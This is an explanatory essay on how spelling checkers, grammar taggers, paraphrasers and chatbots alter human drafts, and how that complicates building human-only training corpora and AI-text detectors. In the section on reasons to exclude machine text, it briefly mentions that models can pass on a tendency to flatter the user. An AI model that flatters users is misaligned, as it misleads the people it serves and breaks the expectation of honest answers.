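# Grammar checkers, paraphrasing tools and the line between human and machine text

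## Why training sets of human text have to deal with writing tools

The builders of a human-only corpus, a collection of text for training language models, try to exclude everything a language model wrote. Developers of new language models want such corpora, and researchers who build detectors need them as a standard of human writing. A detector is a program that estimates, from the finished text alone, whether or how much a language model wrote or edited it. But software now changes much of what people write before it reaches readers. Spelling and grammar checkers have corrected people's drafts for decades, and two of the best-known writing products, Grammarly and QuillBot, now generate whole sentences as well. Anyone who assembles a human-only corpus has to decide what to do with text that a person drafted and software then changed.

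### What a model takes from its training text

A language model is a function that takes a string of tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training in two stages. In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In post-training, they teach it to give good answers, for instance with examples of ideal responses or with rewards from a second model that grades its output.

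The difference between a draft and a corrected draft matters most in pre-training. At this stage, a model is not trained separately on spelling or grammar. It learns whatever patterns help it predict the next word, including common mistakes. It roughly copies the frequencies in the corpus, so software that alters those frequencies alters the model a little. If a small share of writers in the corpus type "could of" for "could have", a well-trained model will give "of" a small probability in that position. A grammar checker that corrected all those drafts before publication would push the probability towards zero, even though no language model had touched the text. A tool that inserts certain words more often than writers do would also shift the probabilities of those words.

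### Three reasons to keep machine text out

The best-known reason is model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when developers train models repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A model tends to produce common wordings slightly too often and rare ones not often enough. A model trained on that output starts from a narrower range and narrows it further. Developers draw much of their training text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the archive's make-up could matter a great deal for model collapse, depending on how developers weight the archive in training.

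Even if variety did not decline, a new model could still inherit another model's favourite phrases and tendencies, such as flattering the user, that the new developer never chose. Visokay and colleagues expect that in the extreme case future models would write less like people and more like earlier versions of themselves.

The remaining reason has less to do with building better models than with keeping a record of how people write, which machine text spoils. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay for the US-based Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) counted some typical features of machine prose on web pages dated after November 2022. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the em dash went from 5.8 to 11.2 uses per 10,000 words and the Oxford comma from 34 to 56. A list of words that language models use especially often, including "delve" and "tapestry",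 went from 12 to 26. The rise was uneven, as em dashes stayed below 6 until the end of 2024, while most of the growth in the listed words had happened by late 2023. The starting figures probably rest on few pages, since little dated after November 2022 existed yet. A linguist cannot tell from these counts whether people have taken up new habits or machines have written more of the sentences. Separating the two would take a corpus of text that people are known to have written.

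How strict to be depends on which of these reasons matters. A rule-based checker flags or corrects text using hand-written patterns, dictionaries or grammars. When it corrects a misspelling, it removes very little variety and passes on hardly any habits, so the change matters little to someone worried about model collapse or inherited habits. But someone studying how often writers confuse "affect" and "effect" loses a data point when a checker corrects the mistake. A paraphrase by a language model is a problem for all three reasons, because it replaces the person's choice of words with the model's.

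### Authorship after an edit

Suppose a person writes, "My grandmother teached me to bake bread when I was five year old." A grammar checker changes two words and returns "My grandmother taught me to bake bread when I was five years old." Few people would deny that the person wrote this. A chatbot asked to improve the same draft might return "I learned breadmaking at five, under my grandmother's patient guidance." The grandmother, the bread and the age still come from the person, but the software added the patience and supplied nearly all the wording.

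*EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. When a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, the text is heterogeneous. Every word still has one author, and someone could in principle mark the boundary. When a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the text is homogeneous. Even if the model replaced every word with a synonym, each sentence would still express the person's ideas, so neither "human" nor "machine" would be the right label for any individual word. Several rounds of editing, some by people and some by software, make authorship even harder to separate. *EditLens* therefore estimates how far the text has moved from the draft, on a scale from 0 to 1, instead of assigning authorship.

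A corpus builder has to turn a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or no, because each document either goes into the training set or stays out. So the builder has to decide what must come from a person, and how much of it, for a document to count as "written by a person". The bread example shows two candidates, the content and the wording, and a person may supply one without the other.

### What a date cut-off keeps out, and what it costs

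Many dataset builders avoid the decision by taking only human text from before a cutoff date. The collection in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) has more than 370,000 texts from eight domains, including news, medicine and legislation, all from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *When Detection Fails* (2025), a study of machine-written social media posts, uses 11,000 human posts from X/Twitter, with a cutoff of March 2022. The human texts behind EditLens also predate the 2022 wave of language models. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) takes its human samples from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The paper's only argument that the samples are human-written is that text compiled in 2019 "was not algorithmically generated".

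A cutoff date works well against generative rewriting, in which a language model replaces a passage with new text based on the draft. Few people had a chatbot to rewrite their paragraphs before ChatGPT, and Grammarly introduced generative AI only in 2023, according to the company history in *Built with people at the center* by Superhuman (the name Grammarly's parent company took in 2025).

A 2022 cutoff is much less effective at excluding text edited with older software. ITKeyMedia's *A Unified Platform for AI-Driven Productivity Across Apps and Workflows* reports that Grammarly dates from 2009 and had one million daily users by 2015. QuillBot released its paraphraser in 2017 and dates its push to one million users to 2019. A web corpus from 2019 very likely contains a large amount of machine-corrected text and some machine paraphrase, so the year alone is not enough to support the inference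 that *DeBERTa-Sentinel* draws from it. Moving the cutoff back to 2016 would exclude text paraphrased with QuillBot but not text corrected with Grammarly, and no cutoff that leaves a usable amount of web text would exclude spell-checked text.

Detectors are a poor guide to how much older text was edited with writing tools, because their makers build them on the assumption that older text is human. Thai and colleagues used older texts as their examples of human writing, so any Grammarly correction or QuillBot paraphrase in those texts was labeled human in training. Visokay and colleagues estimate how often their detectors wrongly flag human pages by using snapshots from before 2022, which they assume contain very little machine text. That assumption is sensible for chatbot output, but if someone had run a page through a paraphraser in 2019, a correct flag would probably count as an error.

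A training corpus with a fixed cut-off date misses more writing every year. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on machine-written code, lists the dates at which developers say their models' training data end, and the latest are in June 2026. A corpus that stops in November 2022 lacks more than three and a half years of the writing available to those models, including the events and new vocabulary in it. The cut-off also excludes a great deal of human text. In Pew's July 2026 sample, about two-thirds of the dated pages from after ChatGPT's release showed no significant sign of AI. On that estimate, the cut-off discards nearly two apparently human pages for each one that a model wrote or reworked, and the corpus that remains does not show how people write now.

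### How much text passes through the tools

The companies' figures suggest that writing tools are too widely used for a builder to drop every doubtful document without losing a lot of text. Grammarly puts its users at over 40 million people and 50,000 organisations. Superhuman gives 40 million as the number of daily users, though for its whole range of products, which includes an email program and a document editor. It also says that it analyses 200 billion words a day, which would be 5,000 for each daily user. That is more than most people write, so the count probably includes some text several times, and analysing a word is not the same as changing it. A Grammarly press release from mid-2025 gives a more concrete figure of over 50 million emails a week that the software helps to revise. QuillBot claims more than 35 million monthly writers and 5.3 billion inputs a year to its paraphraser.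 Nobody outside these companies has audited the figures, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for tool-edited text to be a marginal case.

General chatbots add to this, and the evidence about them is better. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, had a language model classify messages from about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, about a quarter of all messages and about 40% of work-related messages were about writing. About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied, and the rest asked for new text. At 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, that would be roughly 400 million requests a day to modify users' text.

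But the two-thirds figure is broad, because Chatterji and colleagues include translation and the generation of arguments or summaries along with editing and critique. A summary keeps little of the original wording, and a critique may not change the text at all. Requests to edit or critique a text, which are closest to what a grammar checker does, made up 10.6% of all messages, or somewhat under two-fifths of the Writing total. The sample also covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out the business and university plans where much professional editing presumably takes place. More recently, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had over a billion users and that writing was still among the leading uses.

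It is harder to establish how much of this ends up on the web, where developers collect training text. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of Common Crawl's 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran all 490,000 pages through Open Pangram, a freely available version of the EditLens detector, and counted those scoring 0.2 or more as showing meaningful signs of AI authorship or editing. In July 2026, one page in ten met that threshold. Many pages on the web are older than ChatGPT, and the share was 35% among pages with a publication date after its release. However, only 10 to 15% of pages carry such a date, and they are not a random selection.

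In Pew Research Center's samples from 2021 and 2022, the free version of the detector classified about 1% of pages as machine text. Pew's researchers also ran 62,370 pages through the commercial version, which gave very low shares for the early snapshots. They concluded that the free version had misclassified some human pages rather than found early machine text. The 10% for 2026 may therefore include about one percentage point of the same error, and it leaves out any machine text the detector missed.

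The more serious limit for a corpus builder is that Pew's figure puts all pages scoring 0.2 or more in a single category. That category can include both pages that a model wrote from a prompt and pages that a person drafted and a model then reworked. A page with lighter edits counts as human if it scores under 0.2. The figure therefore cannot show how many of the flagged pages began as a person's draft.

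Visokay and colleagues arrive at a much higher figure from the same archive. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, used two detectors and corrected statistically for false alarms and misses. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, against Pew's 10% a month earlier. They criticise Pew for reporting the detector's raw count. The samples also differ, because Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters, which removes menus and login screens. It is unclear how much of the threefold gap each of these choices explains, so the level is best treated as uncertain for now. Both series climb steeply after 2022, so the upward trend is not in doubt. Like Pew, Visokay and colleagues count text that a model revised together with text that it generated,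 so neither study separates the two.

A corpus builder in 2026 therefore faces a large and growing body of text that people wrote and software then changed. Rejecting all of it would exclude most current writing and, if the rule were applied strictly, much older writing too. But if the builder accepts all of it, the corpus will include passages in which a language model chose nearly every word. The builder needs a limit between these extremes and a reason for it. Here, "draft" means the text as the person wrote it, before any tool changed it. The builder has to decide how much correction a draft can undergo before it should no longer count as human text for training.

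## How correction tools moved from rules to text generation

How much a tool can change a draft depends on what it can output. A spelling checker can offer only words from its dictionary, while a chatbot can return any sentence. Over about sixty years, researchers and companies developed several designs between these two. The newer designs did not entirely replace the older ones, and some products run several together. The draft about the grandmother is a useful test for each design: "My grandmother teached me to bake bread when I was five year old." Only "teached" and "year" need correcting.

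### Spelling correction by edit distance

A basic spelling checker flags any word that is not in its list of correct words. To suggest a replacement, it searches the list for words with a similar spelling. Checkers usually measure similarity by edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. Some also count a swap of two neighbouring letters as one edit, because it is a common typing error.

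A program finds the distance by filling in a grid. Let D(i, j) stand for the distance between the first i letters of the typed word and the first j letters of a dictionary word. Turning i letters into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and in the same way D(0, j) = j. Every other cell follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = min [ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

Here c is 0 if letter i of the typed word matches letter j of the dictionary word, and 1 otherwise. The three options stand for deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or substituting one. The last cell of the grid holds the distance between the two whole words.

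The checker flags "teached" because it is not in the dictionary. "Reached", "teacher" and "teaches" are each one edit away, but "taught" is five edits away, so a checker that ranked candidates by distance alone might well suggest "reached". Word frequencies and lists of known mistakes improve the ranking, but they do not help with the second error, "year", which the checker misses because the word is spelled correctly.

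A dictionary-based spell checker can replace a string of letters with a single word from its dictionary. It cannot add or move words, or change a word that is already in the dictionary. The main problem for a human-only corpus is that the checker flags surnames, dialect words and new coinages along with typing errors, because none of them are in its dictionary. A writer who accepts the suggestions too quickly can replace a rare word with a common one.

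### Patterns and parsers

A program has to look at several words together to catch an error like "five year old". Writer's Workbench, a set of Unix programs from Bell Labs around 1980, did this with lists of phrases. One program marked wordy or misused phrases, and others reported measures such as sentence length and readability. The programs did not edit the text, so writers made any changes themselves.

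Later checkers went from fixed phrases to more general patterns. LanguageTool, an open-source checker that Daniel Naber began in 2003, stores many of its rules as patterns that anyone can read. A pattern describes a run of words by their spelling, dictionary form or part of speech, and comes with a message and usually a suggested replacement. A rule of this type for the grandmother's sentence could look for four things in a row:

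1. a form of "be", such as "was"
2. a number greater than one
3. "day", "week", "month" or "year" in the singular
4. the word "old"

When all four occur together, the rule suggests making the time word plural. It correctly changes "was five year old" to "was five years old", but it also flags "These are five year old records", which needs hyphens, not a plural. An exception for cases in which a noun follows "old" would prevent this, but it depends on the program's part-of-speech labels, so a wrong label brings the false alarm back. The rule also misses "my brother, five year old at the time", because there is no form of "be" before the number. Checkers of this type grow by accumulating narrow rules and exceptions, and each rule covers only the cases its author foresaw.

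Pattern matching cannot catch some errors. In "The box of old letters are in the attic", the neighbouring words "letters are" look fine, and a program can find the mistake only by identifying "box" as the subject. That takes a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. IBM's Epistle (later renamed Critique), a research system of the early 1980s for checking business letters, first tried to parse each sentence under a strict grammar. If that failed, it relaxed certain conditions, such as subject-verb agreement in number, and tried again. A sentence that parsed only without the agreement condition contained an agreement error, and the parse showed which words were involved. Two of Epistle's designers, George Heidorn and Karen Jensen, later joined Microsoft, which put its own parser-based grammar checker into Word 97.

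A rule-based checker can suggest only replacements that someone wrote down or that come from a dictionary of word forms, and its developers can identify the rule behind each suggestion. Some rules are still more harmful to a corpus than others. A rule that replaces "in order to" with "to" corrects no error, but if millions of writers accept it, the longer phrase becomes rarer in what they publish, though phrases that aren't on the checker's list are unaffected.

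### Correction as translation

Researchers in grammatical error correction (GEC), the task of automatically correcting errors in sentences, borrowed the methods of machine translation so that systems could learn corrections from examples. They treated faulty English as the source language and correct English as the target. The training material consists of sentences written by learners of English, each paired with a version corrected by a teacher or another fluent speaker.

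A statistical system takes a draft d and searches for the correction c that maximises P(c) × P(d | c). The first factor is the probability of c as a piece of English, estimated from a large body of correct text. The second is the probability that a writer who meant c would have typed d. A phrase-based system estimates this second factor from a table of phrase pairs. If "five year old" is often paired with "five years old" in the training data, the table includes that pair. The first factor also favours "five years old", which is much more common after "was". In practice, systems combined these two scores with others and weighted each one. *Phrase-based Machine Translation is State-of-the-Art for Automatic Grammatical Error Correction* (2016) presented the method as still among the best.

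Neural systems then replaced the phrase table with a single network that takes in the draft and outputs the correction one word at a time. The probability of a whole correction is the product of the probabilities of its words, each of which depends on the draft and on the words already chosen:

P(c | d) = P(c₁ | d) × P(c₂ | c₁, d) × P(c₃ | c₁, c₂, d) × …

*GECToR* (Omelianchuk, Atrasevych and colleagues, 2020) reported that this had become the preferred approach. It had also reached ordinary users. Google announced in 2018 that grammar suggestions in Google Docs would use machine translation.

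A translation system can output any sequence of words in its vocabulary. It stays close to the draft only because of its training. In most training pairs, most of the words stay the same, so the network learns to copy. It can still replace a correct but unusual word with a more common one. Omelianchuk and colleagues were more concerned with practical drawbacks. The systems were slow, needed a great deal of training data, and returned a new sentence without an explanation, so another program had to work out what kind of error each change addressed.

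### Tagging words instead of rewriting them

GECToR, a model from researchers at Grammarly, labels each word of a draft with an operation instead of writing a new sentence. A simple program then carries out the operations. Omelianchuk and colleagues used a list of 5,000 labels. One means "keep", one means "delete", 1,167 add a particular word after the current one, and 3,802 replace the current word with a particular other word. The remaining 29 are for grammatical changes, such as making a noun plural, changing the form of a verb or joining two words with a hyphen.

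The grammatical labels save a lot of space because a single "make plural" label covers thousands of separate replacements. The full list could express 98.1% of the corrections in CoNLL-2014, a standard test set. A list of the same size without the 29 grammatical labels would have expressed 89.5%.

To train the model, the researchers had to convert pairs of faulty and corrected sentences into labels. Their program used a modified edit distance to match each word of the faulty sentence to the closest stretch of the corrected one, then looked for the operation that turned the word into that stretch. Training began with nine million sentences containing artificial errors and continued with about a million pairs from real writing, mostly by learners.

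The model labels all the words at once, so it is fast. On the same test and hardware, five passes took 0.40 seconds, while a translation system took between 0.71 and 4.35 seconds, depending on how many alternative sentences it tracked. But each word can receive only one label per pass, and some corrections depend on others, so the program runs the model again on its own output. Omelianchuk and colleagues show this with "A ten years old boy go school". The first pass adds a hyphen after "ten" and changes "go" to "goes". The second makes "years" singular, adds the other hyphen and inserts "to". The third adds the full stop. The first pass makes most of the corrections, 787 of the 958 made in four passes over the test set. *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), which builds on GECToR, likewise gives four passes as the maximum.

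Developers can also decide how cautious the tagger should be. GECToR adds a constant to the probability of "keep" and leaves a sentence alone unless the model's estimate of an error passes a minimum. In one version, these settings raised the share of changes that agreed with the human annotators from 66.7% to 77.5%, but lowered the share of annotated errors that the system corrected from 49.9% to 40.2%. Two products that use the same model could therefore make quite different numbers of changes to the same draft.

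For the grandmother's sentence, "year" takes the plural label. "Teached" is harder because a dictionary of verb forms would not list it, so the model needs a label that replaces the word with "taught". If "taught" is not among the 3,802 replacements, GECToR cannot produce it. *An Extended Sequence Tagging Vocabulary for Grammatical Error Correction* (2023) describes the same problem with spelling, since the tagger can correct a misspelling only if the correct word is on its list. The paper adds a label for spelling errors. When the neural network assigns that label, the program passes the word to SymSpell, a separate spelling corrector that uses a much older technique, edit distance.

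This design matters for a human-only corpus because the words that the tagger labels "keep" are the writer's own. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) explains that GECToR rebuilds the corrected text from the original sentence and the tags. Yet GECToR starts from a pretrained language model, such as RoBERTa, which learned English by filling in missing words. A rule that barred every text a language model had processed would therefore exclude a draft in which GECToR changed one plural. A sensible rule would depend on what the model could write, which in GECToR's case was very little.

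Grammarly published GECToR's code, but publication does not show that the company's product ever ran this model, or for how long.

### Rewriting to an instruction

*CoEdIT* (Raheja, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) rewrites text according to a user's instruction, such as "Make the sentence simpler", whereas a tagger has one fixed job. GECToR's acknowledgements list Raheja among the team's Grammarly colleagues. CoEdIT's researchers started with FLAN-T5, a family of language models that Google had already trained to follow instructions. They trained three sizes further, from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, on about 82,000 examples, each made of an instruction, a source text and the desired result. Roughly 20,000 of these were grammar corrections and 15,000 were paraphrases. In the others, sentences were simplified, joined more smoothly, or made more formal or more neutral.

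The examples show that "editing" can change a draft's wording and even its meaning. In a paraphrasing pair, "Do you know where I was born?" becomes "Do you know my birthplace?" In a simplification pair, the source refers to what forecasters consider a hurricane's most treacherous aspect, but the target omits the forecasters and states only that a storm surge "is considered" the most dangerous one. A pair for neutral wording changes an "exposé" to "statements", removing the claim that somebody uncovered something. Raheja and colleagues restricted their tasks to edits that add no new information, although they allowed some change of meaning for style. Even so, a model trained on such pairs learns that a good edit can drop a detail.

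The test results show that generating text and editing it are different skills. A baseline that returned every input unchanged averaged 27.6 points across Raheja and colleagues' editing tests, against 27.4 for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. GPT-3 and similar models often repeated the input or continued with unrelated text. The smallest CoEdIT model, over 200 times smaller than GPT-3, did well by comparison, and CoEdIT beat the ChatGPT of early 2023 on most tasks. Models have since improved so much that the ranking is out of date, but the finding that a model has to learn when to leave text unchanged still holds.

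A current chatbot edits in essentially the same way as CoEdIT, but with much broader training. It receives the instruction and the draft, then generates the answer token by token. It has no "keep" operation, so it generates even the words that stay the same. If the draft contains "bread", the word appears in the new version because the model assigned it a high probability at that position.

A tagger leaves a word alone unless it assigns some other label, but a generator has to reproduce every word it should keep, so small risks of error add up. For illustration, if a model copied each of those words correctly with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, it would have about a 37% chance of copying 1,000 of them without a slip. Real slips are not independent, and a good model told to fix only spelling may copy far more reliably.

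A word that the model copies correctly is still the same word, so how it was produced cannot affect a model that later trains on the text. Generation matters to a corpus builder because it removes the limit on what else might change. The same chatbot can make two corrections to the grandmother's sentence or turn it into the one about "patient guidance", depending on the request and partly on chance. *Langsmith* (2020), a revision system for academic writers, shows the role of chance. Given a rough sentence defining grammatical error correction, it offered several polished versions. Most kept the term, but one defined "Spelling Error Correction" and another "Lexicalized Grammatical Error Correction". Both read well, so a hurried writer could have picked either and published a definition of something else.

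### What a QuillBot user controls, and what QuillBot keeps private

Text generation is well suited to paraphrasing because a paraphraser is supposed to change the wording and keep the meaning, while a corrector is supposed to keep as much of the wording as it can. Language models were used to paraphrase at least three years before ChatGPT was released. *Paraphrasing with Large Language Models* (2019) describes how to adapt a next-word model to the task and includes sample paraphrases from OpenAI's GPT-2.

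QuillBot, which is older still, grew out of a joint thesis by two students at the University of Illinois, Anil Jason and David Silin, according to The Daily Illini's *UI startup incorporates AI to improve writing* (2019). Rohan Gupta, the third founder, told the newspaper that QuillBot helped international students make their writing sound "native".

The user pastes a text into a box on the left, chooses a mode and presses a button, and the new version appears on the right. QuillBot's *AI Paraphrasing Tool* sets a limit of 125 words at a time for free users, who can repeat the process as often as they like. The mode has the largest influence on the result. QuillBot's *What are modes?* lists ten:

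- Standard, the default, balances new wording against the old meaning.
- Fluency fixes grammar and makes the fewest changes.
- Formal, Academic, Simple and Humanizer aim at a particular tone.
- Creative makes bold changes and "may slightly change the meaning".
- Shorten cuts words, and Expand increases the word count by adding details.
- Custom follows a description that the user types in.

Only the Standard and Fluency modes are free. Expand is the most troubling mode for corpus builders because it adds details. If the user didn't supply those details, they must come from the software, and the result is no longer a paraphrase in the usual sense.

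A second control, the Synonym Slider, sets how many words the tool replaces. It has four levels and starts at the second. QuillBot's help page warns that a higher setting may alter the meaning, and it is a better guide than the product page, which promises new phrasing without any change of meaning. Elegant Themes' *QuillBot AI Review* tried the lowest and highest settings on two short sentences, and the only difference between the results was that "struggle" became "battle". This is only one example, and the review expected more changes in longer texts, but it suggests that the slider can matter less than the choice of mode.

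QuillBot marks replaced words in red and restructured sentences with a yellow line, and shows the longest unchanged run of words in blue. Users can click on a word to pick another synonym, or select one sentence and paraphrase it again. They can also "freeze" a name or phrase to keep it unchanged, and compare the results of several modes side by side, as Gupta explains in Ness Labs' *Building the most powerful AI writing companion with Rohan Gupta*. The colours are lost when the user copies the text out, and a web page containing the finished paragraph doesn't record the mode or the slider setting.

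QuillBot explains much less about how it rewrites text, but it seems to have worked one sentence at a time. QuillBot tells users that a missing space after a full stop makes the model treat two sentences as one, and that a line break counts as the end of a sentence. Scribbr's *Best Paraphrasing Tool* tested QuillBot and found that it did not combine sentence fragments, apparently because it looked at each sentence individually. Scribbr and QuillBot have the same owner, which makes a critical finding more credible. However, the test was done when QuillBot had seven modes, and the current version may work differently.

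QuillBot says that its software learns from datasets of good and bad writing, and from users who ignore a suggestion, but it doesn't name a model. Scribbr's paraphrasing tool runs on QuillBot, and *What technology is used to power our Paraphrasing Tool?* describes it only as "advanced language processing technology". QuillBot's researchers Chambers, Silin and Gimpel give the most technical account in *Compressing Large Language Generation Models with Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. Distillation reduces the computing needed by training a small model to imitate the output of a large one. The article shows that the company worked on text generation, but not that the live paraphraser uses a distilled model.

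None of these accounts gives the size of the model, the texts it learned from, or the dates on which one model replaced another. They also don't explain whether the ten modes are ten models or one model with ten instructions. A corpus builder therefore could not reproduce what QuillBot did to web text in 2019 by running the 2026 version on old drafts.

### How the products grew into each other

Grammarly began in 2009 as a spelling and grammar checker. Its article *How We Use AI to Enhance Your Writing* (2019) described a system that combined rules, patterns and machine learning. If many users ignored a suggestion, the company's linguists and researchers adjusted the algorithm behind it. By then the suggestions also covered clarity and tone. Spero (2025), in *A trusted proofreading tool now uses AI to write for students*, dates the shift towards AI writing to 2019, when Grammarly introduced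 a tone detector that used both rules and machine learning. Spero was writing for Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors and so has an interest in dating the shift early.

A better-documented turning point came on 9 March 2023, when Grammarly announced a generative writing assistant called GrammarlyGO. Users could now ask it to write new text or rewrite existing text. In August 2025 the company added writing agents, which are separate AI tools for jobs such as predicting how readers will react. That October it renamed itself Superhuman, after an email program it had bought earlier in the year, and kept "Grammarly" as the name of the writing assistant. The announcement of the new name (Grammarly, 2025) also introduced Superhuman Go, an assistant that works across applications and whose agents can "draft in [the user's] voice".

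Superhuman has continued to expand since. In June 2026 it bought GPTZero, a well-known AI detector (Nichols, 2026, *Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, acquires AI detector GPTZero*), and in November it extended its Go assistant to Grammarly and its other products (Faisal, 2026, *Superhuman Expands Its Go AI Assistant Across the Whole Suite*). In March 2026, after complaints, it withdrew Expert Review, a feature that offered suggestions in the manner of well-known writers and scholars. Observer's *As Superhuman Builds an Always-On A.I* (2026) reports that the feature also led to a class-action lawsuit over consent.

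By late 2026, Grammarly's *Free AI Writing Assistance* listed a grammar checker next to a paraphraser, a translator, a chatbot, a detector and a "humanizer", which rewrites text to sound less machine-written. Johnivan (2025) reports in *Grammarly Goes 'Superhuman' With Major AI Rebrand and New Tool Launch* that the generative features can write entire drafts from a prompt.

QuillBot began as a rewriting tool and later added both grammar checking and text generation. The company says it had success with a grammar checker in 2021, the year it became part of Course Hero, an education company now called Learneo. Learneo added LanguageTool in 2023, so a largely rule-based checker and a generative paraphraser now have the same owner. According to Ness Labs, QuillBot's Co-Writer, a workspace for whole documents, has a "Suggest Text" button that proposes the writer's next sentence. By mid-2026, QuillBot's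 product page also listed a chatbot, a story generator and an email writer.

Grammarly began as a grammar checker and QuillBot as a paraphraser, but the two companies now sell much the same range of tools. A corpus builder could once have roughly inferred how a draft had been changed from a note that the writer "used Grammarly" or "used QuillBot". In 2026, either note could mean that the tool corrected a comma, paraphrased a page or generated an essay from a one-line prompt.

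Writers no longer need a separate product. Word could suggest rewrites of sentences by 2020, and in 2023 Microsoft added Copilot, which can draft a passage or offer new versions of a selected one. Google added "Help me write" to Docs the same year, with options to rephrase, shorten or elaborate. Apple followed in October 2024 with Writing Tools, which work in most places where a user can type on a recent iPhone, iPad or Mac. In Apple's menu, "Proofread" is next to "Rewrite", so a user can choose a light correction or a new version with one tap.

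### Whether users can tell which suggestions a model wrote

Grammarly marks some of its generative features. Leeds Beckett University's *Does Grammarly use generative artificial intelligence (AI)?* tells students to look for pencil and lightbulb icons and for labels such as "Improve it". Students must acknowledge any use of these features, and can switch them off to avoid using them by accident. Grammarly's *Our Commitment to the Responsible Innovation and Development of AI* describes users clicking the lightbulb and typing a prompt. Users who request a new paragraph this way are unlikely to mistake it for a spelling correction.

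It is less clear how the software produces its ordinary underlined suggestions. In 2019 Grammarly began to colour them. According to Engadget (2019), red stood for correctness, blue for clarity and purple for tone, and Knight, in *Grammarly color-codes its suggestions for easier classification*, adds green for suggestions that make a text more engaging. The colours sort suggestions by topic but do not show how the software arrived at them. A blue line under a wordy phrase would look the same whether it came from a hand-written list or a neural network. The company's 2019 description of its system mentions both rules and machine learning. Grammarly also quotes the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote that the company trains everything from deep neural networks to "simple, rule-based programs".

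Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, tested Grammarly's website for Carleton College in October 2025. Mechanical suggestions on spelling, grammar and conciseness appeared as underlined text, while the AI tools sat in a sidebar. One AI tool, "Proofreader", blurred the line between the two, because Barker describes it as a stronger version of the ordinary suggestions. It offered categories such as "tighten word choice" or "clarify key argument", then went through the document paragraph by paragraph, and the user accepted or discarded each change. Barker could not establish how it chose the categories and calls the mechanism "obscure". Nearly all the AI tools, including the paraphraser, used this accept-or-discard format.

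A generated rewrite can look like proofreading. A program can have a language model rewrite a paragraph, compare the result with the draft, and show the differences one at a time. The writer sees a list of small corrections and may accept them all without noticing that together they make a new paragraph.

Faisal's report gives some indication of how much of this may now happen without a request. Superhuman claims that its systems make more than 100 billion calls to large language models a week. Spread over 40 million daily users, that is about 360 calls per user per day (Faisal's "thousands" would need a much larger total). Few people press a rewrite button hundreds of times a day, so most of the calls presumably run in the background while people type. Some calls may only classify a sentence or check a suggestion, without producing text that the user sees. Still, the figure makes it unlikely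 that language models are used only behind the lightbulb.

Grammarly mixes rule-based and model-based suggestions in one interface. It labels the features that users start themselves, but its colours do not show whether a suggestion came from a rule or a model. QuillBot's colours show which words the paraphraser changed, and QuillBot's description of its software does not distinguish rules from models either.

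Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, told Observer that there is a clear line between tasks that suit AI and those that do not. He said reporters can use AI for research, but it reflects badly on the writer and the outlet if AI "sneaks into the actual writing". A reporter who accepts underlined suggestions in his company's own product cannot be sure when that happens, and so might unknowingly give a wrong answer if a corpus builder asked whether a language model had written any of an article.

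## What correction, fluency editing and paraphrase each keep of a draft

When writers say a tool only corrected an article, they may mean that it fixed three verb endings or that it reworded every paragraph, one accepted suggestion at a time. These operations differ mainly in how much of the draft they keep. A short draft by a learner of English is enough to compare them: "She have lived in Leeds since ten years and like it very much."

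### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Aim | The Leeds draft afterwards | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal correction | Make the sentence grammatical with the fewest changes | She has lived in Leeds for ten years and likes it very much. | Most of the words, the structure and the meaning |
| Fluency edit | Make an understandable sentence read more naturally | She has lived in Leeds for ten years and really enjoys it. | Many of the words, most of the structure and the meaning |
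| Paraphrase | Find new wording for the same meaning | Leeds has been her home for a decade, and she is very fond of it. | The meaning |
| Rewriting that adds or removes content | Make the text richer, shorter or more persuasive | After ten years in Leeds, she still loves its parks and friendly neighbours. | The topic and some of the facts |

The minimal correction changes three words and leaves the other ten in place. The fluency edit changes more at the end of the sentence, replacing the whole phrase "like it very much" although its only error was a missing "s".

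*JFLEG* (Napoles, Sakaguchi and Tetreault, 2017) separates minimal edits from fluency edits by length. It defines a minimal edit as a change of one or two words that fixes a plain grammatical error, and a fluency edit as one that rewrites or reorders a clause or changes more than two neighbouring words. This distinction is easy to apply, but a short edit isn't always necessary. For example, replacing "very much" with "a lot" changes two words without correcting an error.

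The paraphrase keeps only five words of the draft ("Leeds", "and", "she", "very" and "it") and makes the city the subject of the first clause. Its meaning is close to the draft's but not identical, since calling Leeds "her home" claims a little more than that she has lived there. In the draft, "it" could mean the city or her life there. "Enjoys it" leans towards the life and "fond of it" towards the city, so both editors made a choice that the writer had left open. The last version in the table changes the meaning more, adding parks and neighbours that are not in the draft.

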